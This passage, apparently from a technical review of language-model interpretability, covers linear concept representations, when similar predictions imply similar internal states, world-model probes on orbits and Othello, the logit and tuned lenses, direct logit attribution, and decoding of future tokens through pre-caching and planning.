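Here log *p*(*c* | *x*) is a vector with one entry for each combination of concept values. If two contexts differ only in one yes-or-no concept, such as gender, the terms for the other concepts cancel. The difference between their states lies along the same direction whether the contexts concern a man and a woman or a king and a queen. Adding a multiple of this direction to a state shifts the odds of the concept, and a linear probe can read those odds.

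Premise 1 is stronger than it seems. If a story gives a phone number and repeats it a page later, the number itself must be one of the concepts, because nothing else can carry it forward.

Premise 5 is a bigger problem. By Bayes' rule, a concept that changes the odds between two tokens becomes more or less probable depending on which of them appears. So if swapping one token for the other barely changes the probability of any concept, no concept or context can change those odds much. Those odds determine the state, so the premise, taken literally, makes the state nearly the same for every context, unless the differences between the token rows are tiny or nearly parallel. It also rules out using both "the" and "le" if the language of the text is a concept. The paper's informal explanation limits the premise to concepts relevant to the context, which would be less restrictive, but the formula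 covers all concepts.

Liu and colleagues tested the theory's consequences on Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 models, using word pairs for 27 binary concepts. For each concept, they computed a direction from the differences between paired representations and trained a linear classifier. Each classifier aligned closely with its own concept's direction and much less with the others. This result fits the theory, but it would be likely even if the theory were false. A classifier that separates the two halves of a set of pairs tends to align with the differences between them, and unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular.

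The result also doesn't account for the belief-state experiments. These experiments fitted linear maps to the probabilities themselves, not their logarithms. Premise 4 also requires an observer to become nearly certain of the hidden state, and an observer of Mess3 never does.

### When predictions are close but not equal

Two separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions. The usual measure of how much they differ is the KL divergence, the average extra loss from using one model's predictions on data generated by the other. The KL divergence can be small even when the models' states are very different. Suppose two models use the original toy unembedding matrix and give "trumpet" a probability of 0.999. One gives "horn" 0.0009 and "thing" 0.0001, and the other gives "horn" 0.0001 and "thing" 0.0009. The KL divergence is only 0.0018, but the state is about (2.2, −4.8) in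 the first model and (−2.2, −11.4) in the second.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved a formal version of this in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* They imagine a model whose token rows are arranged around a circle, with each context's state closest to the row for its most likely token. A second model has the same tokens in a different order, and each cluster of states moves with its token. Every context keeps the same top token, but the clusters have different neighbours, so no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. Lengthening all the rows pushes the probability of the top token towards 1 in both models. In a simulation, increasing the row length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence between the models from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map connects the two sets of states, stayed around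 0.001.

If each context in the data has only one correct continuation, two models can also come arbitrarily close to zero loss with states that no linear map connects. Real text often allows several continuations, and a model has to give each of them the right probability, which determines more of the geometry of its states. But most of the vocabulary is still very unlikely at any given position, and how a model ranks those tokens barely affects its loss.

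The paper's example with trained networks is weaker than the theorem. Two image classifiers with nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, had a mean canonical correlation of 0.55. One placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and the other placed them between automobiles and horses. But the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their predictions were not close, and the example shows only that similar losses don't guarantee similar states. In synthetic tasks, wider networks learned more similar distributions and more similar states, so the states of large language models may differ less than in the worst case.

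Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, found a measure that does give a guarantee. They centre each model's logits so that they average zero, and take the root mean square distance between the two sets:

*d*² = average over contexts of ‖*u*(*x*) − *u*′(*x*)‖²

If *d* is small enough, a linear map nearly connects the states. KL divergence bounds *d* only if no token's probability ever falls below some minimum τ. The bound on *d*² is then the KL divergence times 4(log τ)²/τ. With a vocabulary of 50,000, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.001 therefore guarantees at best that *d*² is below about 23,000.

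One of their bounds also weakens when some direction in the state space has little effect on the differences between token rows. Elhage and colleagues found that the unembedding in large language models mostly involves a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions. Such a model can therefore satisfy the diversity condition even though its predictions only loosely fix many directions.

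An experiment in distillation, where a student network learns to copy a teacher's outputs, showed the practical consequences. The teacher classified bird images, and a linear probe on its states identified attributes such as crest colour with 92% accuracy. A student trained to minimise KL divergence classified the birds with 93% accuracy, but a probe on its states identified the attributes with only 6% accuracy, against 3% for guessing. Probes on students trained to match the logits reached 75% and 72%.

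Some of the gap may come from how well training works with each objective, because the students trained on logits ended up with a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the student trained to minimize it. The states also had only ten dimensions, and Nielsen and colleagues have not yet run the experiment on language models.

These theorems apply only to the final state, just before the unembedding matrix. Identifiability at intermediate layers remains an open problem, since two networks can reach the same final state through different computations. Interpretations based on lenses, which decode those earlier layers, therefore need separate evidence.

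### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical force law

Predicting data accurately is also different from capturing the process that produced it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) designed an inductive bias probe to test whether a model has captured that process. The probe examines how a trained model generalises when it learns a new task from very little data. Despite its name, it doesn't read activations.

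The researcher first proposes a world model, which assigns every input *x* a state φ(*x*). For example, the input could be a list of moves in the board game Othello and the state could be the resulting board. The researcher then creates many small datasets whose labels depend only on the state, fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model on each, and compares its predictions *m*(*x*) for new inputs. With yes-or-no labels, there are two scores:

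respecting state = probability that *m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) when φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′)

distinguishing state = 1 − probability that *m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) when φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′)

A model that gives every input the same label gets a perfect first score but fails on the second. For continuous outputs, Vafa and colleagues compare the model's generalisation with that of an oracle given the true state.

In their main experiment, a transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. After training on 20 billion tokens, it predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. But when they fine-tuned it on simple functions of the planets' masses, velocities and relative positions, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

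They then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*². The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's answers.

The force test is harder to pass than it looks, because the data contain little information about the planets' masses. A planet's mass has little effect on its orbit when its star is far heavier, and the simulation left out the pull of planets on one another. A perfect predictor of positions would therefore hardly need to represent the mass, whereas the oracle was given it. But this can't explain the whole result, because the distance *r* can be computed from the positions, and three of the five formulas don't contain it.

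The Othello results suggest that the models may be picking up which next moves are legal rather than the full board. After next-token training, a transformer's top move was legal around 90% of the time. Yet it scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for the same architecture fine-tuned from random weights. It tended to treat different boards alike when they allowed the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves.

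These experiments show which distinctions a model draws on most readily when it learns a new task. They don't show that the other distinctions are absent from its activations, or that transformers can't learn the underlying law.

### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the training setup and proposes three changes. The first is to represent positions smoothly. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and learned a separate, randomly initialised embedding for each, so the embeddings of neighbouring positions were unrelated at the start. Even after training, a linear map recovered the coordinates from the embeddings with an R² of only 0.86. Using fewer bins, or feeding in the coordinates as continuous numbers, solves this.

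With continuous coordinates, small errors accumulate as the model predicts one position after another. The second change, adding noise to the past positions during training, makes the predictions more stable. With both changes, a transformer that saw up to 100 past positions predicted the orbits well. But its activations encoded the shape of the ellipse (R² around 0.998) better than the gravitational force (R² around 0.9), so the model seemed to have learned Kepler's description of the orbit rather than Newton's.

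The third change, locality, limited the transformer to the two most recent positions. This reversed the pattern, as the R² rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

The reason is easy to see from the physics. If a planet moves only a little between observations, its next position is roughly

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

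Given only two positions, the network has to calculate something close to the acceleration. This simplified dataset has one planet and a fixed sun of constant mass, so the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass, depends only on the planet's position.

The reply shows that the architecture and the context length can decide which of two adequate descriptions a transformer learns, but not that good prediction leads to Newton's law. The ellipse-based model made better long-range predictions, because using more points made it less sensitive to noise. Someone who didn't already know that the law was local would have had no reason, based on the loss, to cut the context to two positions. The simplified data also leave out the masses, so the experiment can't show whether the model would recover their role in the law.

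For an undisturbed planet, a model that uses only the last two positions and one that fits an ellipse to 100 positions predict the same future positions, so even perfect accuracy on such data couldn't show which method a model has learned. A sudden push in mid-orbit could distinguish them, because the first model could follow the new orbit almost at once, while the second would still be influenced by the old orbit.

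The evidence for the Newtonian model also comes from linear probes, which show that the network contains information about the force but not that it would apply this information to a new task, as Vafa and colleagues required. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) illustrate the difference in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, using agents that represent their surroundings as an internal state and predict how their actions will change it. In one demonstration, they left the representation of a pole balanced on a cart intact but added noise to the predicted changes. Probes still recovered the physical state perfectly (R² = 1), but the agent's performance dropped.

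They found a similar gap in trained agents. TD-MPC2, an agent that learned from images, did well at swinging up a pendulum and balancing the pole, although it predicted its own future states poorly. When they removed the parts that estimate rewards and choose actions, and planned with the predicted states alone, its performance fell sharply. This shows that an agent can succeed at its task without learning to predict accurately how its surroundings change. The result doesn't carry over directly to language models, because these agents learn from rewards as well as prediction.

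## The logit lens and the tuned lens

The theorems about identical predictions cover only a model's final state. The simplest way to decode an earlier layer's state is to apply the model's own output step to it.

### Running the output step early

Let *h*_ℓ be the residual-stream vector after layer ℓ, *W*_U the unembedding matrix, and Norm the model's final normalisation. The model's actual logits are

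final logits = *W*_U Norm(*h*_ℓ + everything the later layers add)

The logit lens drops the second term:

logit lens at layer ℓ = *W*_U Norm(*h*_ℓ)

A softmax then turns these scores into probabilities. The method requires no fitting. It works at every layer and token position, so researchers usually show the results as a grid of top-ranked tokens.

*Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b*, a 2023 blog post, follows the prompt "The capital of Germany is" through the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B (numbered 0 to 31), with readings taken at the last word.

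| Layer | What the lens shows |
|---|---|
| 0 | "nt", which often follows "is" (as in "isn't") |
| 11 | "Metropol" and "град", words to do with cities in other languages |
| 14 | Relevant words in English |
| 19 | "Capital" and "Germany" starting to combine into "Berlin" |
| 20–24 | "Berlin" rising from under 1% to 96% |
| 24–31 | "Berlin" losing some probability to words such as "a", "the" and "located" |

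This table doesn't show whether layer 19 used the city words at layer 11, so the words may not be steps in a train of thought.

### Why GPT-2 was readable

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* and tried it on GPT-2. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and then better ones. For a passage containing "GPT-3, an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" before the model's final prediction of "oregressive". By the middle layers, the token the model would finally predict usually ranked near the top.

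The states almost never decoded to the input token, even after a single layer, which puzzled nostalgebraist. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so an unprocessed state would decode to roughly the word that went in. Yet the model could still copy rare words. In a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" became the lens's top prediction only in the last few layers. The model must have kept the information in a form that the lens ranked low. Barez and colleagues describe similar behaviour in some tasks that involve continuing a repeated pattern, where the lens shows a nearly flat distribution until the last few layers.

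nostalgebraist gave two reasons why the trick might work at all. One is that layers only add to the stream, so its coordinates tend to stay the same unless training has a reason to change them. The other is weight decay, a common training penalty on the squared size of the weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. If the size of a change is proportional to the weights behind it, one layer making a change of size 4 costs 16, while four layers making changes of size 1 cost only 4 in total. Both reasons add to the push that every layer receives from the gradient at the output.

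None of this guarantees that the logit lens can read intermediate layers. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate its states at every layer and still compute exactly the same predictions. Suppose an intermediate layer of the earlier toy model holds the final state, (2, 1), rotated ninety degrees to (−1, 2). Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens gives "thing" a probability of 0.72 and "trumpet" only 0.01. The rotated state still contains all the information needed to predict "trumpet", and a later layer can rotate it back.

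### Where the plain lens fails

Some real models behave a little like this. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top-ranked token was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

The lens's readings can be biased even when they look sensible. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities for each token over a large body of text and compared these averages with those of the model's final probabilities. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by a KL divergence of 4 to 5 bits. Between the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, the equivalent divergence was 0.0068 bits.

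This matters if we want to read the layers as a belief that changes as evidence comes in. Suppose the lens gives "the" an average probability of 0.1% halfway through the layers, and the final layer gives it an average of 4%. The later layers then predictably revise "the" upwards, but a rational forecaster's beliefs shouldn't move in a predictable direction. So at least part of the movement must come from the lens.

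Belrose and colleagues identified two causes. First, later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, and the logit lens leaves this out. Second, the coordinates drift. The pattern of variation among the states changes steadily with depth, and often sharply at the last layer. A few entries with very large values add to the problem because they appear at some layers and not others. In Pythia 12B, two of them first appear at layer 4.

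### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for both problems with a learned matrix *A*_ℓ and offset *b*_ℓ for each layer:

tuned lens at layer ℓ = *W*_U Norm(*A*_ℓ *h*_ℓ + *b*_ℓ)

The offset accounts for what the later layers add on average, and the matrix converts between coordinate systems. In the toy example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) turns (−1, 2) back into (2, 1), making "trumpet" the top prediction again. The model, including its unembedding matrix, stays frozen.

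Belrose and colleagues fitted *A*_ℓ and *b*_ℓ by minimising the KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's distribution. This objective does not train the lens to use information that the model ignores. A lens trained to predict the actual next token, as in ordinary language modelling, would learn to use helpful information in a layer even if the model never used it, and would then show predictions that the model was never going to make.

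Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens had a lower prediction loss than the logit lens in every model family they tested, and much less bias. They also identified the directions that affected the lens's output most and erased them from the model's states. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, these directions also tended to affect the model's output most (rank correlation 0.89).

But the target has drawbacks too. The lens learns to anticipate the final output, so its matrix can take over some of the work that later layers would have done. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, chose the plain logit lens for this reason. They wanted to know how close each state was to being readable, and not what it would become. (The Jacobian lens, a more recent method, gets its correction from the model's derivatives instead of fitting it to the output.)

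It can also be hard to tell whether an early prediction comes from the model or the lens. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to the first layer of Pythia-6.9B. More than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most common in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. They concluded that models start from statistical guesses and refine them. But with the logit lens, rare tokens dominated the early layers.

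A less interesting explanation for the common words is that the states contain little information about the next token. A lens trained to match the output could then do no better than predict overall frequencies. Gupta and colleagues ran two checks on this. First, they showed that the lens gave common tokens about the same average probability as the final layer did, but the lens is trained to do that, so the result doesn't rule out the explanation. Second, they trained a new lens in which "the" counted a thousand times less towards the loss, and "the" was still one of the most frequent top guesses in early layers. This is better evidence that the states themselves favour common words, though the other common words still influenced the fit.

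Using a tuned lens instead of the logit lens doesn't always improve results. In an exploratory check on 100 prompts, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that switching to tuned lenses made little difference to its results. *LatentLens* (2026) compared the two lenses on language models that take images as input, at the positions that hold pieces of an image. The tuned lens raised the share of interpretable readings by 1.8 percentage points in one model and lowered it in the other three. This is not very surprising, since the tuned lens is trained to match the model's next-token output, not to show what is in an image.

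### Do layers refine a prediction step by step?

Belrose and colleagues based the tuned lens on the idea that each layer slightly improves a running prediction. They tested this on Pythia 6.9B by comparing each layer's addition with the gradient of the loss. At least 95% of the time, at every layer, the addition pointed in a direction that lowers the loss. They also found that deleting any single layer except the first barely affected the model's predictions, as one would expect if neighbouring layers do similar work.

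The alignment with the gradient was slight, however. The cosine between the two directions never exceeded 0.05 in absolute value, so they were always within 3 degrees of perpendicular. That alignment is far greater than chance would produce in a space with millions of dimensions, but it leaves most of what each layer adds unexplained.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found clearer signs of refinement, but only in the second half of the network. They skipped layers of Llama 3.1 70B while it worked on maths problems. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the current prediction but had little effect on what later layers computed, and almost none on later tokens. The logit lens's output also began to approach the final prediction around the halfway point. Layers in the first half depended much more on one another, so "refining a guess"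 seems a poor description of what they do.

The transition also shows up without a lens. Gupta and colleagues took a state from a model that was classifying a review as positive or negative and put it into the same layer of a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with one of the letters A to D when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a late layer. The tuned lens predicted the depth of this switch well in three of the four models. It failed in Llama 3 8B, where the top tokens included "neutral", which wasn't one of the options.

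*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to the idea that predictions improve smoothly from layer to layer. Oskin trained 12-layer models about the size of the smallest GPT-2. With the logit lens, the final answer became the top prediction and stayed there from layer 9.2, on average. At 39% of positions, this happened only after the last layer. Through most of the network, the attention and feedforward layers wrote in directions almost perpendicular to the final prediction. The last few feedforward layers then added nearly all of the answer.

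Oskin suggests a reason for this arrangement. Attention averages information from different positions, and if that information were in the output's coordinates, the averaging would mix each position's prediction with its neighbours'. To test this, Oskin took the vectors that attention averages and rotated them ten degrees towards the output directions. This raised the loss 64 times as much as rotating them ten degrees in a random direction. When each position kept its own vector, with no averaging, the ratio fell to 1.05. Oskin also trained models with a penalty that pushed every layer to decode to the final answer, and stronger penalties made the models predict worse.

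Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of lens. Oskin's figures show when the answer appears in the output's coordinates, whereas a tuned lens can find it earlier in other coordinates. A model could therefore build up information about the next token gradually and still not represent the answer in the output's coordinates until late layers. The evidence doesn't support the picture suggested by the first GPT-2 plots, in which the model has a guess in output form almost from the start and keeps refining it. However, Oskin's models are small, and only five of the nine training runs produced a usable model.

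The last layers don't always improve the answer either. Curth and colleagues gave models short stories about families that ended in sentences like "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". In every model, family words became readable about two-thirds of the way through the layers, but in almost all of them these words lost probability in the final layers. For the longest chains of relations, Phi-4-Reasoning's accuracy reached 50% at intermediate layers but was 10% at the end, where its top token was often a blank line to fill in. The researchers suspect this is partly because they didn't use the format the model was trained to expect.

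### When a correct answer gets lost

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, tested models on counting how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and most models did little better than chance. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered "1". Yet linear probes on the word's last token recovered the correct count with more than 80% accuracy at most layers, even when the model's answer was wrong.

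The researchers then used the logit lens to track the gap between the probabilities of the model's wrong answer and the correct one. The gap widened towards the final layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, they attributed probability shifts of about 9% to the last layer's attention, 8% to its MLP, and 4% to the previous layer's MLP. In LLaMA3.2-3B, nearly all of the effect, about 7.5%, came from the last MLP. They concluded that these components suppress a correct answer that the model has already computed.

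The lens results are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Datta and colleagues used only cases where the model answered wrongly, so the gap had to end up in favour of the wrong answer. If early layers give all the candidates little probability, the gap will widen as one candidate's probability rises, whether or not the correct answer was ever ahead. The probes were also less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, so some of the information seems not to reach that position. The researchers do have some separate evidence from interventions. Restoring the normal output of one attention head in Qwen's last layer made the correct answer less likely.

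This kind of failure shows why choosing a training target involves a trade-off. A tuned lens fitted on these counting prompts would learn to reproduce the wrong answers, but one fitted on ordinary text may still reveal what the model discards. Belrose and colleagues showed this with prompts whose worked examples had wrong labels. In BLOOM and two GPT-Neo models, the tuned lens's answers at an earlier layer were more accurate than the models' final answers.

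### Reading single components

The final state is a sum, so the same output step can decode each term separately. In the toy example, the last layer adds (1.5, −0.5) to the state (0.5, 1.5). The layer therefore contributes 1.5 to the logit of "trumpet" and −0.5 to that of "horn". The earlier state contributes 0.5 and 1.5, so the final logits are 2 and 1. In a real model, the final normalisation rescales the whole sum, so researchers hold that scale fixed and apply it to every term. Decoding the terms separately is called direct logit attribution, and it works for a layer, an attention head or a single unit in a feedforward network.

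The individual vectors that make up a feedforward layer's output can be easier to interpret than the whole output. The output is a sum of these fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number that depends on the input. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) decoded individual vectors from GPT-2 and asked graduate students to look for patterns in the top 30 tokens. One vector's top tokens included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". About 37% of the top tokens fitted some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. For the outputs of whole layers, the figure was 12% after leaving out punctuation and common function words.

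Geva and colleagues also found that these vectors work mostly by raising tokens' scores. When the leading token dropped sharply in the ranking, the strongest vectors still gave it a score slightly above zero on average, so it fell because other tokens rose more. The gap that Datta and colleagues measured could widen in the same way, without any component lowering the correct count's score.

A component's readout may have little to do with the model's final answer. *Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b* reports that the attention output at layer 24 of Llama-2-7B tends to decode to countries and places. For the prompt "Pineapples are a delicious fruit", the readout was related to Hawaii, but the model's continuation was about eating pineapples fresh or in drinks.

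The reverse problem is more serious. A component can be essential to the answer and have no direct effect on the logits, because it writes something that only a later layer reads. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) used vocabulary scores to describe what a mid-network component writes. The description had almost no correlation (−0.02) with what the receiving component responds to, even though the two components interact. Describing both in the receiving layer's coordinates raised the correlation to 0.28.

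Direct attribution can also credit a component for effects that later layers cancel. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found that six attention heads in the third layer of a four-layer model read the output of a first-layer head and write roughly its negative, removing about 90% of it. Direct attribution still counts the original output in full.

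For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", attribution suggested that the early head favoured "bottom" over "top". When Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its apparent contribution stayed the same, so the head was not using the cupboard sentence. They recommend trying prompts with different correct answers and checking attributions with activation patching, which replaces a component's output during a run and so also captures its effects through later layers.

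## What hidden states hold about tokens further ahead

The logit lens and the tuned lens decode a state into a prediction of the next token, but a state can also hold information about later ones. The network trained on RRXOR, for instance, kept distinctions that made no difference to the next bit. In language models, researchers can sometimes decode words several tokens before the model writes them. This information can be there for reasons other than planning.

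### How later losses shape earlier states

Training adds up the losses at all positions, and later positions can read earlier states through attention. In "Miles Davis plays the", the model uses the state at "Davis" to predict "plays", and at "the" it can read that state through attention for information about his instrument. If "trumpet" then gets too little probability, the gradient flows back along the same path and adjusts the weights so that the state at "Davis" holds more of the information useful for the later prediction.

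To write this down, let *L*_j be the loss at position *j*, and let θ_i be the weights as the model uses them at position *i*. (The weights are the same everywhere, but it helps to treat each position's copy as separate.) A change to θ_i can affect the loss at *i* and at every later position, so

total gradient = Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∂*L*_j / ∂θ_i

The terms with *j* = *i* improve each position's own prediction, while those with *j* > *i* reward a position for storing information useful only for later predictions.

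*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls this kind of storage pre-caching and contrasts it with breadcrumbs, which are features that help with the next token and happen to help later as well. A model plans when a word it will write later changes what it writes now.

| Explanation | What happens at "Davis" | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-caching | The model retrieves "trumpet", which doesn't help it predict "plays" | The information disappears if training blocks the gradients from later positions |
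| Breadcrumbs | The model represents "jazz musician", which makes "plays" more likely and later helps with "trumpet" | The information survives when training blocks those gradients |
| Planning | The model already represents "trumpet" as the word to reach, and writes "plays the" because of it | Replacing "trumpet" with "Illinois" makes the model write "was born in" instead |

Pre-caching and breadcrumbs explain how training produced the information, while planning describes what the model does with it, so planning can overlap with either. If "trumpet" influences the choice of "plays", representing "trumpet" lowers the loss at "Davis". Training could therefore produce a plan without pre-caching.

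*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. The representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word (forward planning) and to write a context that leads up to it (backward planning). Decoding the word is not enough to show planning, because a probe could also predict the future outputs of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which has nothing to plan.

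### Training without the later gradients

To measure pre-caching, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models by blocking all gradient terms with *j* > *i*. They began with an artificial task in which preparing for later positions helps. Each position receives a random number *x*, and the right output is usually *x*. But with probability *p* it is the sum of sin(10*x*) over the ten previous positions, which a small network can't easily compute all at once.

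An ordinary two-layer transformer learned to compute sin(10*x*) at every position and add up the results when the sum was required. It did this even when *p* was 0.01 and about 90% of the stored values were never used. Its loss, divided by *p*, was below 0.1 at every setting. The myopic models' losses were between 0.97 and 1.26, where 1.26 is the loss from always answering zero.

On ordinary text the difference was much smaller. A model with GPT-2's smallest architecture reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier tokens at all had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model got about 94% of the benefit of context. This suggests that later positions mostly use breadcrumbs. In the Pythia models, however, pre-caching mattered more as model size increased, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

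### Future Lens

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) was the first attempt to decode later tokens from a single hidden state. GPT-J-6B continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". Pal and colleagues tried to recover "York" from the state at "in", before the model had written "New".

One method extends the tuned lens. It fits a linear map from the state at "in" to the final-layer state at the next position, then applies the model's output step. (The Jacobian lens also takes later tokens into account, by averaging over future positions.) Another method fits a map from the state directly to the vocabulary. The other two transplant the state into an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and let the model continue. The more successful of the two replaces the words of that prompt with ten learned vectors that make the information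 easier for the model to use.

With the learned prompt, the researchers correctly predicted the token after next more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% using word-pair frequencies alone. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, whereas accuracy for the next token was highest at the last layer. Accuracy for the token after next also rose with the model's confidence, from 26% in the least confident group to 95% in the most confident.

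These figures overstate what the state holds by itself, because the transplanted run also receives the intervening token. It has "New" as input when it predicts "York". The linear maps work without that token, and at layer 14, where the learned prompt did best, they were right only about 25% of the time. Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where the model's next-token prediction was correct, which are probably easier than average.

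### How far ahead the information reaches

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) measured mutual information (how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another) instead of using labelled probes. They trained a network to compress each group of hidden states into one of a limited number of codes. They then measured how much the code for the prompt's states revealed about the code for the final-layer state at each later token.

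The answer depended on the task. In an artificial grammar, where most constraints are local, the information fell to about a fifth of its initial value by ten tokens ahead. In a path-finding task, the model received the connections of a graph in random order and had to write a route of four or six nodes. Here the information stayed high. On the short routes, the prompt's states revealed more about the second intermediate node than about the first, as if the model had worked backwards from the goal. (Models trained to predict several tokens at once showed no consistent difference.)

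The prompt contains the whole graph, though, so its states must hold the facts that determine the route even if the model hasn't worked it out yet. A second test deals with this better by using problems with two correct routes and one decoy. On short routes, the prompt's states shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct route the model didn't take as with the decoy. On long routes, they shared 1.45 times as much. The model seems to have partly separated good routes from bad ones before writing, but the measurement doesn't show that it compared the routes.

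Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, tried to decode whole paragraphs from Llama-3.2-3B's hidden states at the blank line between paragraphs. In one method, they transplanted the states into a copy of the model with an otherwise empty prompt. In the other, they fitted a linear map from the states to a text embedding, a vector that a separate model can turn back into text.

| Source of the reconstructed paragraph | Average similarity to the real one |
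|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Transplanted states | 0.43 |
| Empty prompt plus the paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Linear map to a text embedding | 0.55 |
| Full context, generated again | 0.82 |

The linear map recovered the general subject 76% of the time, compared with 43% for the transplant. It recovered more than basic details only 3% of the time, compared with 15% for the transplant. Outlines of a whole document, decoded from the end of the prompt, were weak on everything except the subject.

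Pochinkov and colleagues use a much looser standard for planning than Hanna and Ameisen, since they count decodable information as planning, but their timing results suggest a simpler reading. In Gemma-2-9B, they ran the transplant at tokens around the break between two paragraphs on different topics. The average similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The new topic became prominent just when it was useful for predicting the second paragraph's first word, as one would expect from breadcrumbs.

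### Where seemingly useless features come from

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) traced individual features back to the gradients that produced them. They call a feature useless at a position if a perfect next-token predictor could do without it there. Besides direct learning and pre-caching, they identify a third source of features, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position may also appear at others where it isn't.

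To separate the three, they pick a layer and a position *i*, and compute the gradients twice. The second time, they treat the state there as a constant, so that no gradient can pass through it. With "stop" marking this second calculation,

direct = ∇*L*_i − ∇*L*_i^stop

pre-cached = Σ_{j > i} (∇*L*_j − ∇*L*_j^stop)

shared = Σ_j ∇*L*_j^stop

The three parts add up to the full gradient. To see which part produced a feature, Rofin and colleagues train a model and use a probe to find the feature's direction. They then repeat the training run with the same random seed and data order. At every step, they measure how far each part of the update moves the feature towards its final value.

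In one toy task, a model reads ten random tokens and must then output whichever token most often followed "A". Marking the tokens that come after an "A" while reading helps with this output, but not with predicting the random tokens themselves. Ordinary models got the first output token right at least 99% of the time. Myopic models got it right only 76% of the time, because models learn to make these marks through pre-caching.

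Vafa and colleagues found that transformers treated different Othello boards alike if the boards allowed the same legal moves. Rofin and colleagues also explain this result. In their analysis, the direct influence was clearly positive for squares that affect the next legal moves (a 95% interval of 2.9 to 12.4) and indistinguishable from zero for the other squares (−4.7 to 2.7). The model still learned the other squares, though less well, because pre-caching and circuit sharing contributed.

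They then trained small language models on children's stories. The myopic ones had a loss of 3.29, against 2.53 for the ordinary ones. This gap of 0.76 is much wider than Wu and colleagues' 0.12, even though the models are smaller, so pre-caching doesn't depend on size alone. The models learned parts of speech and grammatical roles mainly from direct gradients. In the middle layers, pre-caching contributed more to a feature that tracked how far into the story a passage was.

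Repeating the training of a large model would cost too much, so for Gemma 2 2B the researchers estimated the balance from the finished model. They removed one sparse-autoencoder feature at a time and measured the KL divergence between the predictions before and after. The score for a feature *w* is

*Q*(*w*) = total change in later predictions ÷ change in the next-token prediction

A high *Q* suggests pre-caching, and a low one suggests a direct feature. Scores for about 14,600 features ranged from 0.002 to more than 13,000, and features related to code or formal structure were especially common at both extremes.

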